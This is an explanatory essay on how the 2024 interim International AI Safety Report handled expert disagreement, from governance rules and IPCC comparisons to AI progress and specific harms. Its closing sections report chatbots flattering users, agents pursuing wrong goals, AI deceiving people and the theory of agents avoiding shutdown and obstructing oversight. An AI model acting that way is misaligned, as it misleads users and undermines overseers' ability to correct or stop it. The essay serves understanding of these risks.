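# How the 2024 Interim AI Safety Report handled scientific disagreement and uncertainty

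## How the report was written and its rules for disagreement

The interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, reviews research on general-purpose AI. This is AI that can perform a wide variety of tasks, or that developers can adapt to do so. GPT-4, then the model behind ChatGPT, is a typical example. The report covers what such systems could do in early 2024, what harm they might cause, and which technical methods might reduce it. It contains no new experiments and recommends no policies.

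On November 2, 2023, at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England, the countries present agreed to support a report on the state of the science, and the UK, as host, commissioned Bengio to lead it. The UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023) required the report to synthesize existing research, make no policy recommendations, and be ready before the next summit, which was about six months away, in Seoul in May 2024. The UK government published the interim report that May, and the full version followed in January 2025.

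The 75 experts who contributed to the report wrote that they "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major". A minister reading the report would want to know whether a given sentence reflects near-unanimity, a split field or one person's judgment. How well a reader can tell depends on the rules the contributors worked under.

### Who did what

As Chair, Bengio decided the report's scope and had the final say on its text, including the wording. He appointed 16 researchers to write it and 26 senior advisers to guide them. Besides computer scientists, the advisers included Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas of the International Monetary Fund and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament.

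Thirty countries, the EU and the UN each nominated one member of the 32-person Expert Advisory Panel, and Bengio did not choose any of them. Some were serving officials, such as Saif Khan of the US Department of Commerce, and others were professors. The panel commented first on the report's scope and later on the full draft.

A Secretariat inside the UK's AI Safety Institute, a government body, ran the process. It recruited the writers, collected the panel's comments and coordinated the edits that followed. It also advised the Chair on who should write and how to make the text suitable for policymakers. Bengio wrote in the foreword that the UK government had agreed to the scientists' "complete independence".

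### The published rules

The UK government published the rules on February 1, 2024, in 33 short paragraphs, as the *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), subtitled "principles and procedures". Under paragraph 8, the most relevant here, a report should state clearly where experts agree, tell readers "where and why" specialists across the field disagree, and lay out the debate impartially. Other paragraphs call for contributors with a breadth of views, for openness about the limits of the evidence, and for neutrality on policy.

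Explaining why experts disagree about a risk is harder than reporting that they do. A writer has to find the source of the disagreement, which might be a disputed measurement or an assumption about the future that nobody can test yet.

Paragraphs 31 to 33 deal with disputes inside the panel. If a member thinks, for example, that the draft makes mass unemployment sound likelier than the economic literature supports, they can say so at a panel meeting (the rules call for at least two per report), and the Secretariat records the comment. Under paragraph 31, the Chair and Secretariat commit to working toward consensus among the members. The writers might resolve the dispute by softening a sentence or adding the studies the member has in mind.

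If members still disagree, paragraph 32 gives the Chair "a final decision on substance of the differing views". There is no vote, so the Chair could keep a sentence even if all 32 members objected to it. Under paragraph 33, the panel sees a near-final version, and a member who still objects may have that view noted in a footnote or an appendix. The disputed sentence stays as the Chair left it, and the rules don't require the Chair to answer the objection.

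Under these rules, the interim report included a one-page appendix, "Differing views", which only one panel member used, Ciarán Seoighe of Ireland. Outsiders cannot tell why the other 31 did not use it, because the rules do not require anyone to publish the panel's comments. Those members may have been content with the report, the Chair may have addressed their objections before publication, or government nominees may have seen little to gain from objecting in public.

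Paragraph 33 also applies only to panel members. The deepest technical disagreements were arguably among the writers and senior advisers. Stuart Russell of Berkeley, a senior adviser, has argued for years that machines more capable than people could escape human control. Arvind Narayanan of Princeton, another senior adviser, is among the best-known critics of such warnings. The rules gave neither of them the right to have an objection printed.

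There is a reasonable case for this, since writers and advisers worked on the text itself, and a disagreement is more useful to readers in the relevant chapter, next to the evidence, than in a note at the back. But advisers could only recommend that a disagreement be included, and the chapters that do include one don't name who holds each view. When the text attributes a view to "some experts", they might be contributors to the report or people who had no part in it.

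The disclaimer makes attribution even harder, because it states that the report "does not represent" the opinions of Bengio, of any single writer or adviser, or of any government that backed the work. Taken literally, this means that nobody has to hold the views in the document, including the person who had the final decision on every sentence. The disclaimer was clearly meant to let people who disagree put their names to the same text, but it also means that a reader cannot cite Russell's or Narayanan's presence on the list as evidence that either accepts a particular claim.

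### Sources and outside input

Much AI research appears as preprints before peer review, so the writers could not use peer review as their filter. They committed instead to using "high-quality sources" and listed six criteria. A high-quality source makes an original contribution, engages thoroughly and accurately with earlier work, discusses objections in good faith, describes its methods and justifies the choice of them, is open about their limits, and has been influential among scientists.

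These are sensible criteria for a research paper, but it is unclear from the list whether a source must meet all six. The references suggest that the writers did not apply the criteria strictly, since they include Midjourney's product documentation and OpenAI's web page announcing its video generator Sora. This matters little because the writers cite both as examples of models, not as support for an argument. A larger problem is that the criteria only determine which sources qualify. They don't help a reader decide which of two qualifying studies to believe when their results are opposite.

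Bengio seems to have seen the problem. In the Chair's note at the end, he promised that the writers of the next report would sometimes state more openly how convincing they found individual studies, judging them by their methods. This matters in a document about disagreement because two groups of experts can be equally vocal even when one has much stronger evidence.

According to the same note, Bengio excluded input from private-sector representatives to avoid conflicts of interest, and took input from only a "very limited set" of civil society organizations. The exclusion was not complete, because Japan's nominee to the panel was Hiroaki Kitano of Sony. Company research also appears throughout the references, where an asterisk marks any item that an AI company published and any preprint with at least half its authors at one. Excluding company comments protected the text from lobbying, but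 it also meant that the people who knew most about unreleased models had no chance to correct it. Bengio acknowledged that companies had driven most of the recent advances, and invited them to submit evidence for the full report.

### Comparison with the IPCC

In its press release, *International expertise to drive International AI Safety Report*, the UK government named the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science, as an inspiration for the rules. Like the UK's rules, the IPCC's governing principles (2013) direct members to seek consensus and, where they fail, to have "differing views" recorded on request. The IPCC also requires those views to be explained, which the UK's paragraph 33 does not.

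Two larger parts of the IPCC's method did not make the crossing. One is its defined vocabulary for uncertainty. Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010), in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, ask author teams to rate each key finding on two things: the evidence (limited, medium or robust) and the agreement among experts (low, medium or high). From these the team can derive a level of confidence, on a five-step scale from "very low" to "very high". Where the evidence allows a probability, the team can use words with fixed meanings:

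| Term | Probability of the outcome |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The team must also include in the chapter a "traceable account" of how it got from the evidence to the rating. Groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it, so Mastrandrea and colleagues suggest that each author write down a private estimate before the discussion starts.

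The interim report defines no scale for confidence or likelihood, and its glossary has entries for "cloud labs" and "scaffold" but none for terms of this kind. Instead, the report uses "some", "many" and "most" to describe how widely a view is held. According to the report, most experts agree that AI could not yet do useful household tasks with a robot, and many economists expect new jobs to make up for lost ones, possibly completely. Some experts believe that efforts to build autonomous AI could lead to a loss of control, meaning that society could no longer constrain the systems even if they were clearly causing harm. The writers never specify which field these experts belong to or whether "some" means a twentieth of it or nearly half. They also use "likely" without giving a number.

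One could argue that AI is too unsettled for the IPCC's approach. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2024) observed that AI's impacts are harder to measure and predict than those of climate change. *Confident, likely, or both*, a study of how IPCC authors use the panel's uncertainty scale, also notes complaints that they applied it inconsistently and that the differences between its three sets of terms remain unclear.

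Under the guidance, authors assign no confidence level when a process is poorly understood and report only the state of the evidence and of agreement. "Limited evidence, low agreement" would have fitted several of the interim report's topics. It would also have distinguished disputes over limited evidence from disputes that persist despite plentiful evidence, since "experts disagree" can describe either.

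The other missing part is government approval. IPCC authors write the long chapters, but governments approve the summary for policymakers, and the IPCC's procedures (2013) define approval as "detailed, line by line discussion and agreement". This binds governments to the result. *Governmental Approval*, a Cambridge University Press chapter on the process, explains that once governments have approved a summary, the general expectation is that nobody can question its statements in other multilateral forums. The chapter also describes a growing body of social science that disputes the IPCC leadership's old claim that politics doesn't affect the wording.

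No government had to approve the interim report, so diplomats did not negotiate its wording, but governments were also free to ignore it. There was probably too little time to follow the IPCC's process anyway. The IPCC's expert review normally lasts eight weeks and its government review at least eight more, which together is longer than the time between the publication of the rules in February and the report's release in May. The IPCC also publishes its drafts, the reviewers' comments and the authors' replies, so anyone can see how an objection was handled. The UK rules do not require this, and the omission is harder to explain by lack of time, since these papers could have been published later.

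### Later reports and the Oxford proposal

The procedures changed only slightly in later editions. The January 2025 team worked under the same principles, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), but *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) now listed companies such as Anthropic and Google DeepMind among the reviewers. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) added an early review by outside specialists and softened the disclaimer to "does not necessarily represent". Neither edition lists a Differing views appendix in its contents.

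Morse, Trager and Lall (2025) proposed a stronger right to dissent for a UN panel in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, an Oxford white paper. A council of 40 states would review an annual report by independent experts. Any one state could add a footnote of dissent, but changing the experts' wording would take a two-thirds majority. The experts would follow a norm of including "all credible positions" on an issue. In this design, as in the interim report, the individual right to a note of dissent belongs to the government side, and a scientist in the minority has to rely on colleagues to describe the minority view fairly. The UN General Assembly established a scientific panel on AI on August 26, 2025, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*.

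## The dispute over how fast AI would advance

Several other disagreements in the interim report, such as those over job losses and loss of control, depend partly on how fast AI improves. The report discussed the pace of progress in sections 2.2 to 2.4. It presented past growth as measurable and described disagreement only about future progress.

### The measured trends

Developers train a language model by making it predict the next piece of a text and adjusting it after each mistake. This takes computation, which researchers count in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Scaling means training with more computation and more data. Developers can also improve algorithmic efficiency, which means using better methods to get a better model from the same computation. The Interim Report gave yearly growth rates for computation, data and algorithmic efficiency, and the last column below compounds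 each rate over three years.

| Per model | Growth per year | Over three years |
|---|---|---|
| Training computation | 4x | 64x |
| Training data | 2.5x | 16x |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.5x to 3x | 3.4x to 27x |
| Energy used in training | 3x | 27x |
| Hardware efficiency | 1.3x | 2.2x |

Computation grew much faster than hardware improved, so most of the growth came from companies buying more chips. The report's chart of training computation comes from Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks the inputs to AI. Tamay Besiroglu, a researcher at Epoch AI, was in the report's writing group.

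The growth figures are less precise than they appear. The body of the chapter describes training data as growing about tenfold every three years, which is closer to 2.2x a year than 2.5x. It also describes a "ten billion-fold" rise in computation between 2010 and 2023, but this compares the average notable model of 2010 with the largest of 2023. Thirteen years of growth at 4x a year gives a factor of about 67 million. Still, the Interim Report records no dispute about the general picture, and it says that many researchers credit scaling with most of the recent gains.

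### Whether scaling would be enough

The 2024 Interim AI Safety Report states that experts variously support the possibility of slow, rapid or extremely rapid progress. It does not give a rate for any of these speeds or the number of experts who support each. In the executive summary's version, some experts think a slowdown is "by far most likely" and others think extremely rapid progress is "possible or likely". These two views can overlap, since an expert can expect a slowdown and still think extremely rapid progress is possible.

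The chapter is better on the reasons. It traces the disagreement to how people interpret past progress.

One group of researchers thought the gains reflected real improvements in ability. As models grow and train on more data, their error in predicting text falls along a smooth curve, a pattern called a scaling law, and their scores on broad tests rise. GPT-4 scored 42.5% on MATH, a test of mathematical problem-solving, and later techniques raised its score to 84.3%, close to that of expert human testers. If such scores reflect real reasoning, much more computation and perhaps some moderate new ideas could produce AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks.

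The sceptics thought the test scores overstated the models' abilities. Some models had accidentally trained on the test answers. A model trained on the statement that Olaf Scholz was the ninth Chancellor of Germany could fail to answer who the ninth Chancellor was. Failures like this suggested to the sceptics that deep learning, the method behind all these systems, lacks basic parts of intelligence: causal reasoning, abstraction from a few examples, common sense, and a flexible model of how the world works. They thought that more data would not supply these abilities and that the field would need breakthroughs, which are rare (the most important recent one, the transformer architecture, dates from 2017), so human-level AI could be many years away.

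The Interim AI Safety Report then called the two views "not necessarily incompatible", because current systems could reason less well than most people and still improve with each generation. Researchers were already trying to add slow, step-by-step reasoning and the ability to act autonomously. If that worked, both sides would have been right, since the sceptics were describing the systems of 2024 and the optimists were predicting how they would develop.

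This reconciles the two groups' descriptions of the present, but their forecasts still conflict on whether the existing approach, with moderate additions, will reach human-level reasoning. The passage also doesn't explain how to tell a moderate innovation from a breakthrough. That distinction soon mattered, when OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, a model it had trained by reinforcement learning (rewarding successful attempts) to reason at length before answering.

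Recent disclosures make it possible to separate this change from ordinary scaling. Jared Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published figures for pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning. Lower is better. Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer and co-wrote one of the first papers on scaling laws. A Chinese trade-press article, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), sets OpenAI's losses beside scores on AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks:

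| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 was much better than o3 at predicting text but clearly worse on the index. The sceptics can fairly say that bigger pretraining runs did not produce the jump in reasoning. But o1, o3 and the leading models of 2026 are all deep learning systems, so the evidence so far is against the stronger claim that progress would need a different paradigm.

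Epoch AI also found the jump when it analyzed whether progress had accelerated. On three measures, reasoning models had a one-off gain and then improved roughly two to three times as fast as other models, while a fourth measure showed no acceleration. Several changes occurred within the same few months, including more reinforcement learning and more computation per answer, so Epoch AI cannot attribute the gains to any one of them.

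### Whether abilities appear suddenly

Scaling laws predict average performance, but not when a model will acquire a particular skill. The interim report describes abilities that appeared only in larger models, such as adding large numbers accurately when told to work step by step. Some researchers call these abilities emergent. Dangerous skills might also appear without warning.

Other researchers suspect the suddenness comes from the scoring. Suppose a model gets credit for a sum only if all ten digits of the answer are right, and its errors on each digit are independent. As its accuracy per digit rises from 50% to 80% to 95%, its share of correct sums rises from 0.1% to 11% to 60%. A graph of correct sums would show a sudden jump even though the model's accuracy per digit improved steadily.

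The 2024 Interim AI Safety Report handled this dispute well. It explained that disagreement over whether abilities emerge suddenly depends on the choice of metric and on whether emergence is defined as requiring a sudden jump. It was right to leave open how far ahead anyone could predict a new ability, because a smoother metric gives a warning only if someone thinks to use it before the ability appears.

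The dispute was still open in late 2026. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued that pretraining loss could give early warning of abilities nobody has tested for yet. Kaplan agreed that the loss helps forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but it cannot reflect what reinforcement learning adds later. According to 机器之心, the independent evaluator METR found that OpenAI's loss had been falling 4 to 10 times faster since early 2026, without a matching acceleration in the capabilities index. Researchers in 2024 mostly argued about how ability varies with a model's size, and a good part of the later surprise came from a training stage their graphs left out.

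### Whether scaling could continue

Even someone convinced that scaling works could doubt that companies could continue it. The Interim AI Safety Report discussed limits on data, chips, energy and money, and described ways around most of them.

Developers might run short of good online text by 2030. However, training on the same text four times gives roughly the benefit of four times as much text (further passes help less), and adding computer code improved performance on language tasks about as much as doubling the language data. Chip factories take three to five years to build. AI was on course to need at least 70 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2026, about as much as Austria uses, but a single data centre with a 960-megawatt supply could power a training run 100 times the size of GPT-4's. The largest technology companies had enough cash to pay for training runs 100 to 1,000 times the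 size of the latest ones. The Interim Report didn't say which of these limits developers would reach first, or when.

Funding for computing has not run out so far. Josh You found in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that the company spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. This spending includes the cost of serving customers as well as training.

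The supply of chips looks like a tighter constraint. *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* estimates that the world's total AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3x a year since 2022. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* finds that the amount added each quarter has grown more slowly since 2024, at about 2.5x a year. If the largest training runs grow faster than the supply of chips, each record run takes a bigger share of the world's capacity, which cannot continue indefinitely. Developers have also been making their runs longer, which accounts for about a third of scaling since 2018. Epoch AI expects that training computation could grow more slowly after 2027 if this trend ends.

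### The projection for the end of 2026

The chapter's most testable statement is its projection for the end of 2026. If trends continued, some models would by then use 40 to 100 times the computation of the largest earlier models, with methods 3 to 20 times more efficient.

The executive summary's baseline is models published in 2023, while section 2.4 uses models "currently published", meaning in spring 2024. Over three years, computation growing 4x a year would increase 64x, and efficiency would increase 3.4x to 27x. Starting in April 2024 instead gives about 42x for computation and 3x to 19x for efficiency. The published range for computation includes both results, but the one for efficiency fits the later start better. Multiplied together, the two published ranges imply that the best models of late 2026 would have the equivalent of 120 to 2,000 times the earlier computation.

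The largest 2023 model with a publicly reported figure was Inflection-2, at 1e25 FLOP (a 1 followed by 25 zeros). The projection therefore implies between 4e26 and 1e27 FLOP. Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5e26 FLOP, which is 50 times Inflection-2 and within that range. Epoch AI now estimates that training computation for leading language models has grown about 5x a year since 2020. Three years of growth at that rate would be 125x, which is above the range, but no known model is that large.

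The projection has not been confirmed. Inflection-2 was the largest model only among those whose developers had published a training compute figure. Google announced Gemini Ultra in December 2023 and released it in February 2024, early enough to include in the later of the two baselines. Outside estimates put its training compute at around 5e25 FLOP, which would make Grok 4's only ten times larger. Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, also warns that Epoch AI's indirect estimates can be off by a factor of 30, and that almost none of the leading models of the past year has even a crude estimate.

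Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, wrote in December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released that year used less than 1e26 FLOP, and many of them much less, as 机器之心 reported. These include models that were ahead of all others when they came out. The projection did not prepare readers for this. A commenter replying to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, guesses that the largest Claude models used more, but less than ten times the computation of Inflection-2 was evidently enough to reach the frontier. Kaplan explains this by saying that recent gains have come mainly from better algorithms.

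This complicates the old argument about scaling. The optimists of 2024 expected a lot more computation and perhaps some moderate new ideas, but at Anthropic the ideas seem to have contributed more to progress. Computation still matters a great deal because researchers need it for experiments, generating data and reinforcement learning, but it no longer goes mainly into making single training runs larger. Ritchie points out that factories and power grids limit progress from know-how far less than progress from computation. The four limits that the Interim Report examined may therefore constrain the pace less than either side assumed.

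### What most experts agreed AI could not do

According to the interim report, most experts agreed that AI in early 2024 could not perform useful robotic tasks such as housework, reliably avoid false statements, or develop "entirely novel complex ideas". Later results can't refute these statements, because they described AI at the time, but can show how long they stayed useful to a policymaker.

Results in mathematics soon cast some doubt on the statement about novel ideas. In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, enough for a gold medal. The models had to find proofs for problems they had not seen. But the people who set an Olympiad already know the solutions, so the result is better evidence of difficult reasoning than of entirely novel ideas.

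In March 2025, Google DeepMind launched Gemini Robotics, a model that controls robots directly, and showed it folding paper and packing a snack into a bag. Such demonstrations don't establish that a robot could do chores reliably in an unfamiliar home, so they don't settle the statement about housework. There is also no agreed threshold for "reliably" avoiding false statements, and the Interim Report did not set one.

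### Later wording and the current pace

The January 2025 report kept the three speeds almost unchanged. It raised the projection for the end of 2026 to the top of the earlier range, about 100 times the computation used for 2023's largest models, and added a projection of 10,000 times by 2030. OpenAI released its first o3 results after the report was finished, so Bengio added a note saying progress might stay fast or even accelerate.

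The 2026 report made a more useful change by describing courses that progress could take up to 2030, with examples of what might cause them. Progress could slow, perhaps because of shortages of data or energy, continue at its current rate, or accelerate sharply if AI begins to speed up AI research. Readers can look for evidence of each cause, which they could not do with the terms "slowly" and "extremely rapidly". The interim report had discussed the automation of AI research in only one short paragraph and concluded that its effects were becoming harder to predict.

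There is now some evidence on that cause. Anthropic wrote in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that AI systems had begun to automate more of the process of building themselves, and proposed that the public track how much AI research AI itself performs. In November 2026, METR published an outside check, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR's staff spent eleven weeks on it, interviewing about fifteen Anthropic employees and examining internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

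That figure is highly uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the central estimate as 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

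*METR Time Horizons*, a forum analysis of how long a task AI can complete, found that this length had been doubling about every 3.5 months among models from 2024 and 2025, rather than at the earlier, already fast rate of every 7 months. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 set a record on Epoch AI's index, scoring above the earlier trend for reasoning models, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Events have contradicted only one of the forecasts recorded in the interim report, that of a slowdown by 2026.

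Outsiders will find it harder to judge how much further the acceleration goes. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own, although researchers at Anthropic saw early signs that it soon might. The estimate rests on tasks with clear answers, so a sceptic from 2024 could still question how much of the gain carries over to messier work.

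## Disputes over harms and loss of control

The risks chapter of the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) defines a risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity. The report gives no probability for any of the five harms discussed here. It describes the evidence or the spread of expert opinion instead, in ways that vary a good deal from harm to harm.

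### Disinformation

The Interim AI Safety Report accepted that AI could cheaply produce false text, images and video on a huge scale, and that people often could not tell them from genuine material. It was much less certain that this changed anyone's vote. Deepfakes (realistic fake images and videos) had apparently featured in several national elections, but there was little scientific evidence about their impact. There was also little evidence that large disinformation campaigns work, with or without AI.

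Some experts thought the hard part of misleading millions of people was distributing a lie, since anyone can already make up a convincing one. Research on "cheapfakes", crude edits that need no AI, supported this view, since they might do as much harm as deepfakes. However, social media algorithms often favor engagement over accuracy, which could solve the distribution problem without extra effort. Conversation might also be more persuasive than a post. In one experiment, three exchanges with an AI system reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by 15–20%, and the effect lasted up to two months.

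The chapter's summary box fits poorly with this discussion, because it says AI makes it possible to "generate and disseminate" disinformation on an unprecedented scale. A minister who read only the executive summary would have learned that disinformation had become easier to produce and that watermarks were easy to evade, but not that experts questioned the impact of disinformation.

Later evidence mostly supports the doubters. When AI companies investigated influence operations that used their systems, they found little evidence that people shared the content widely. AI-generated material made up only about 1% of the content flagged as misleading on social media, though this figure would not include any AI text that nobody recognized as AI-generated. However, Bengio and colleagues report that in experiments, AI content changes people's beliefs at least as effectively as content from non-experts.

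### Cyberattacks

On hacking, the Interim AI Safety Report described a lack of evidence rather than a split among experts. It found "no substantial evidence yet" that AI could automate sophisticated cybersecurity tasks. Models could break into a highly insecure website on their own, but researchers had repeatedly failed to get them to complete attacks that needed many steps and some planning. The report added that better planning could let AI find and exploit software flaws at scale without human guidance.

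The full sentence in the interim report is about sophisticated tasks that could tip the balance from defenders to attackers. The executive summary mentions only automation, and that shorter claim quickly went out of date. Bengio and colleagues describe a competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, in which an AI system found 77% of the flaws the organizers had planted in real software. In November 2025, an AI developer reported that an attacker had used its models to automate 80–90% of the work of an intrusion, with people stepping in only for critical decisions.

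It is still unclear whether AI helps attackers or defenders more, because a tool that finds a flaw for an attacker can also find it for the person who has to fix it. The security firm VulnCheck attributes to AI most of a 2026 surge that more than doubled the number of recorded software flaws. Attackers still exploit about 1.4% of recorded flaws, so the number they exploit has also roughly doubled. The Interim AI Safety Report had warned in 2024 that patching takes time and labor, which leaves attackers an opening even when defenders have the same tools.

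### Biological weapons

The dispute over biological weapons is about uplift, which is how much more AI helps a person carry out a harmful task than existing resources such as the internet do. The Interim AI Safety Report found few studies of uplift, with mixed results, and concluded that AI posed no clear current threat but that future threats were "hard to rule out". It did not assess chemical, radiological and nuclear risks because there was too little research.

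The Interim AI Safety Report also noted that nobody had tested whether AI helps people with practical laboratory work, and that experts disagreed about how much more it could help them troubleshoot than an internet search.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues ran such a test in the summer of 2025, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together model the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 77 people to use leading AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Neither group had any instruction beyond safety training and a session on using AI.

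Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed the core tasks. With so few finishers, the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters or multiplying it by 2.6. The AI group did better at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. A pooled analysis suggested that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, although the data were also compatible with no benefit. The interim report questioned in a footnote whether statistical significance is a good measure of this kind of risk. The trial illustrates this problem, since it could easily have missed an increase that would matter to a security official.

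AI made a much bigger difference to work that people could do at a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four tests with expert scores. This fits the interim report's distinction between access to information and hands-on skill. Both studies used models from mid-2025, so they may understate what the models of late 2026 can do.

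The interim report found no clear evidence of uplift and therefore no clear current threat. Several AI companies have since responded to the uncertainty in the opposite way. Bengio and colleagues record that in 2025 companies released new models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons.

### Jobs

According to the interim report, many economists expected new jobs and rising demand in other sectors to offset the jobs lost to AI, partly or completely, as had happened with earlier automation. By 2018, over 60% of workers held jobs whose titles had been unknown in 1940. Other economists thought that AI could destroy jobs faster than the economy created them, especially if companies designed it to replace workers. Forecasts of a dramatic fall in demand for labor were "relatively fringe" among economists.

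That phrase gives readers a rough idea of what most experts think, which "some experts" does not, and the Interim AI Safety Report used nothing as clear for loss of control. However, the report cited no survey to support the phrase, and the judgment it expresses depends as much on how AI will develop as on economics. The few studies of the extreme scenario assume that AI can do virtually all knowledge work more cheaply than people, and they find that wages could collapse. Some AI researchers thought such systems were possible. An economist could accept the studies' reasoning and still call the scenario fringe because they expected AI to improve more slowly.

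By late 2026 there were signs of weaker hiring. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, which found 1.5 million fewer US white-collar jobs than the pre-pandemic trend would predict, a shortfall of about 4.5%. The shortfall came mostly from employers hiring fewer people rather than from layoffs. The researchers caution that higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the gap.

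Recent graduates seem to have fared worse. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, found that among new graduates from the most AI-exposed majors, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13%, partly because more of them went into lower-paying sectors.

This is still far from a dramatic fall in demand for labor. White-collar employment has dropped by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. But the extreme scenario now sounds less odd, and the 2026 report attributes it simply to "other economists".

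### Loss of control: the agreement and the three positions

Section 4.2.3 of the interim report is about AI agents, systems that plan ahead and act on the world to pursue a goal with little human supervision. A loss of control would mean that society could no longer meaningfully determine or constrain what a system does. Alan Turing and other computing pioneers raised this concern decades ago.

Experts broadly agreed that the systems of early 2024 were not capable enough to pose a significant risk of loss of control. The Interim AI Safety Report recorded three positions on future systems. Some experts considered loss of control implausible, some considered it likely, and some considered it unlikely but severe enough to deserve attention.

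These positions overlap. Someone who puts the chance at 1% could belong with those who call it implausible or with those who want to prepare for it, depending on how much weight they give severity. The Interim Report also gives no dates, so "likely" could refer to the next ten years or the next hundred.

The Interim Report distinguished losing control of AI from catastrophe. Computer viruses, for example, have spread beyond recall for decades without causing the internet to collapse. The catastrophic scenarios usually involve AI agents that treat people as an obstacle and have particular abilities, such as finding software flaws, persuading people, automating AI research or copying themselves to other machines. Views on loss of control should therefore depend partly on the evidence about hacking and persuasion.

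People could also give control away. Companies under economic pressure might hand important decisions to AI despite the risks, and the more they relied on it, the harder it would be to supervise. According to the interim report, some actors had stated an interest in deliberately building uncontrolled agents.

### Systems that game their objectives

Developers train AI by rewarding it for doing well on some measure, and a system can score well in ways they did not intend. For example, chatbots had learned to shift their stated opinions toward the user's, regardless of the truth, because this got better feedback. Researchers had observed that such gaming can become more common as systems become more capable, since they can find more ways to reach an objective.

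A system might also learn the wrong goal and pursue it competently. Bengio and colleagues describe an AI agent that researchers trained to collect a coin in a game. The coin was always in the same place during training, and when the researchers moved it, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. In 2024, harmful failures of this kind in more capable systems were still hypothetical.

Some newer and more capable models, however, were easier to control than their predecessors, because developers had better tools for training and supervising them. The Interim Report concluded that it was unclear whether control would become harder or easier. That was fair, but the improvement came from work that developers would have to keep doing, whereas greater capability itself creates more opportunities for gaming.

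### The mathematics of power-seeking

Several mathematical papers had found that many idealized agents would resist human interference if they could plan well enough. These agents would gather resources, obstruct oversight and avoid being switched off, because doing so helps with almost any goal.

A simple example shows why. Suppose an agent can bring about ten outcomes, one of which is being switched off, and each has a random value to the agent. Being switched off has a one in ten chance of being the most valuable, so an agent that always picks the best outcome will avoid it nine times out of ten, even though nobody gave the agent a desire to survive. With a thousand outcomes, it will almost always avoid being switched off. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2021), by Alexander Turner and colleagues, which the report cites, proves more general results of this kind.

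The objection is that an AI's goals are not random, because developers substantially influence what it learns to pursue. If they succeed in making it value obedience, the one-in-ten calculation no longer applies. The writers also cited the philosopher J. D. Gallow's *Instrumental divergence* (2024) as evidence that even a random goal does not imply all of these behaviors.

How much the objection matters depends on how well developers can control the goals, and the gaming examples suggest that their influence is imperfect. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, considered an agent whose goal is chosen at random from those consistent with its training, and showed that it would still probably avoid being switched off in a new situation. The interim report cites their paper both as one that assumes a randomly chosen goal and as support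 for power-seeking under more realistic conditions. Case studies also described AI systems deceiving people without being told to, because deception helped them reach a goal. The interim report treats all this as only weak support for the concern about real systems.

### Why the dispute was hard to resolve

The Interim Report said the disagreement persisted because researchers had no agreed method for estimating how likely loss of control was, or when AI would have the necessary abilities. Researchers can settle a claim about hacking by testing a model on hacking tasks, but loss of control has no past cases to count and concerns systems that do not exist yet. People who disagreed about the pace of progress, or about whether safety research would keep up with it, had no shared way to turn those views into a probability.

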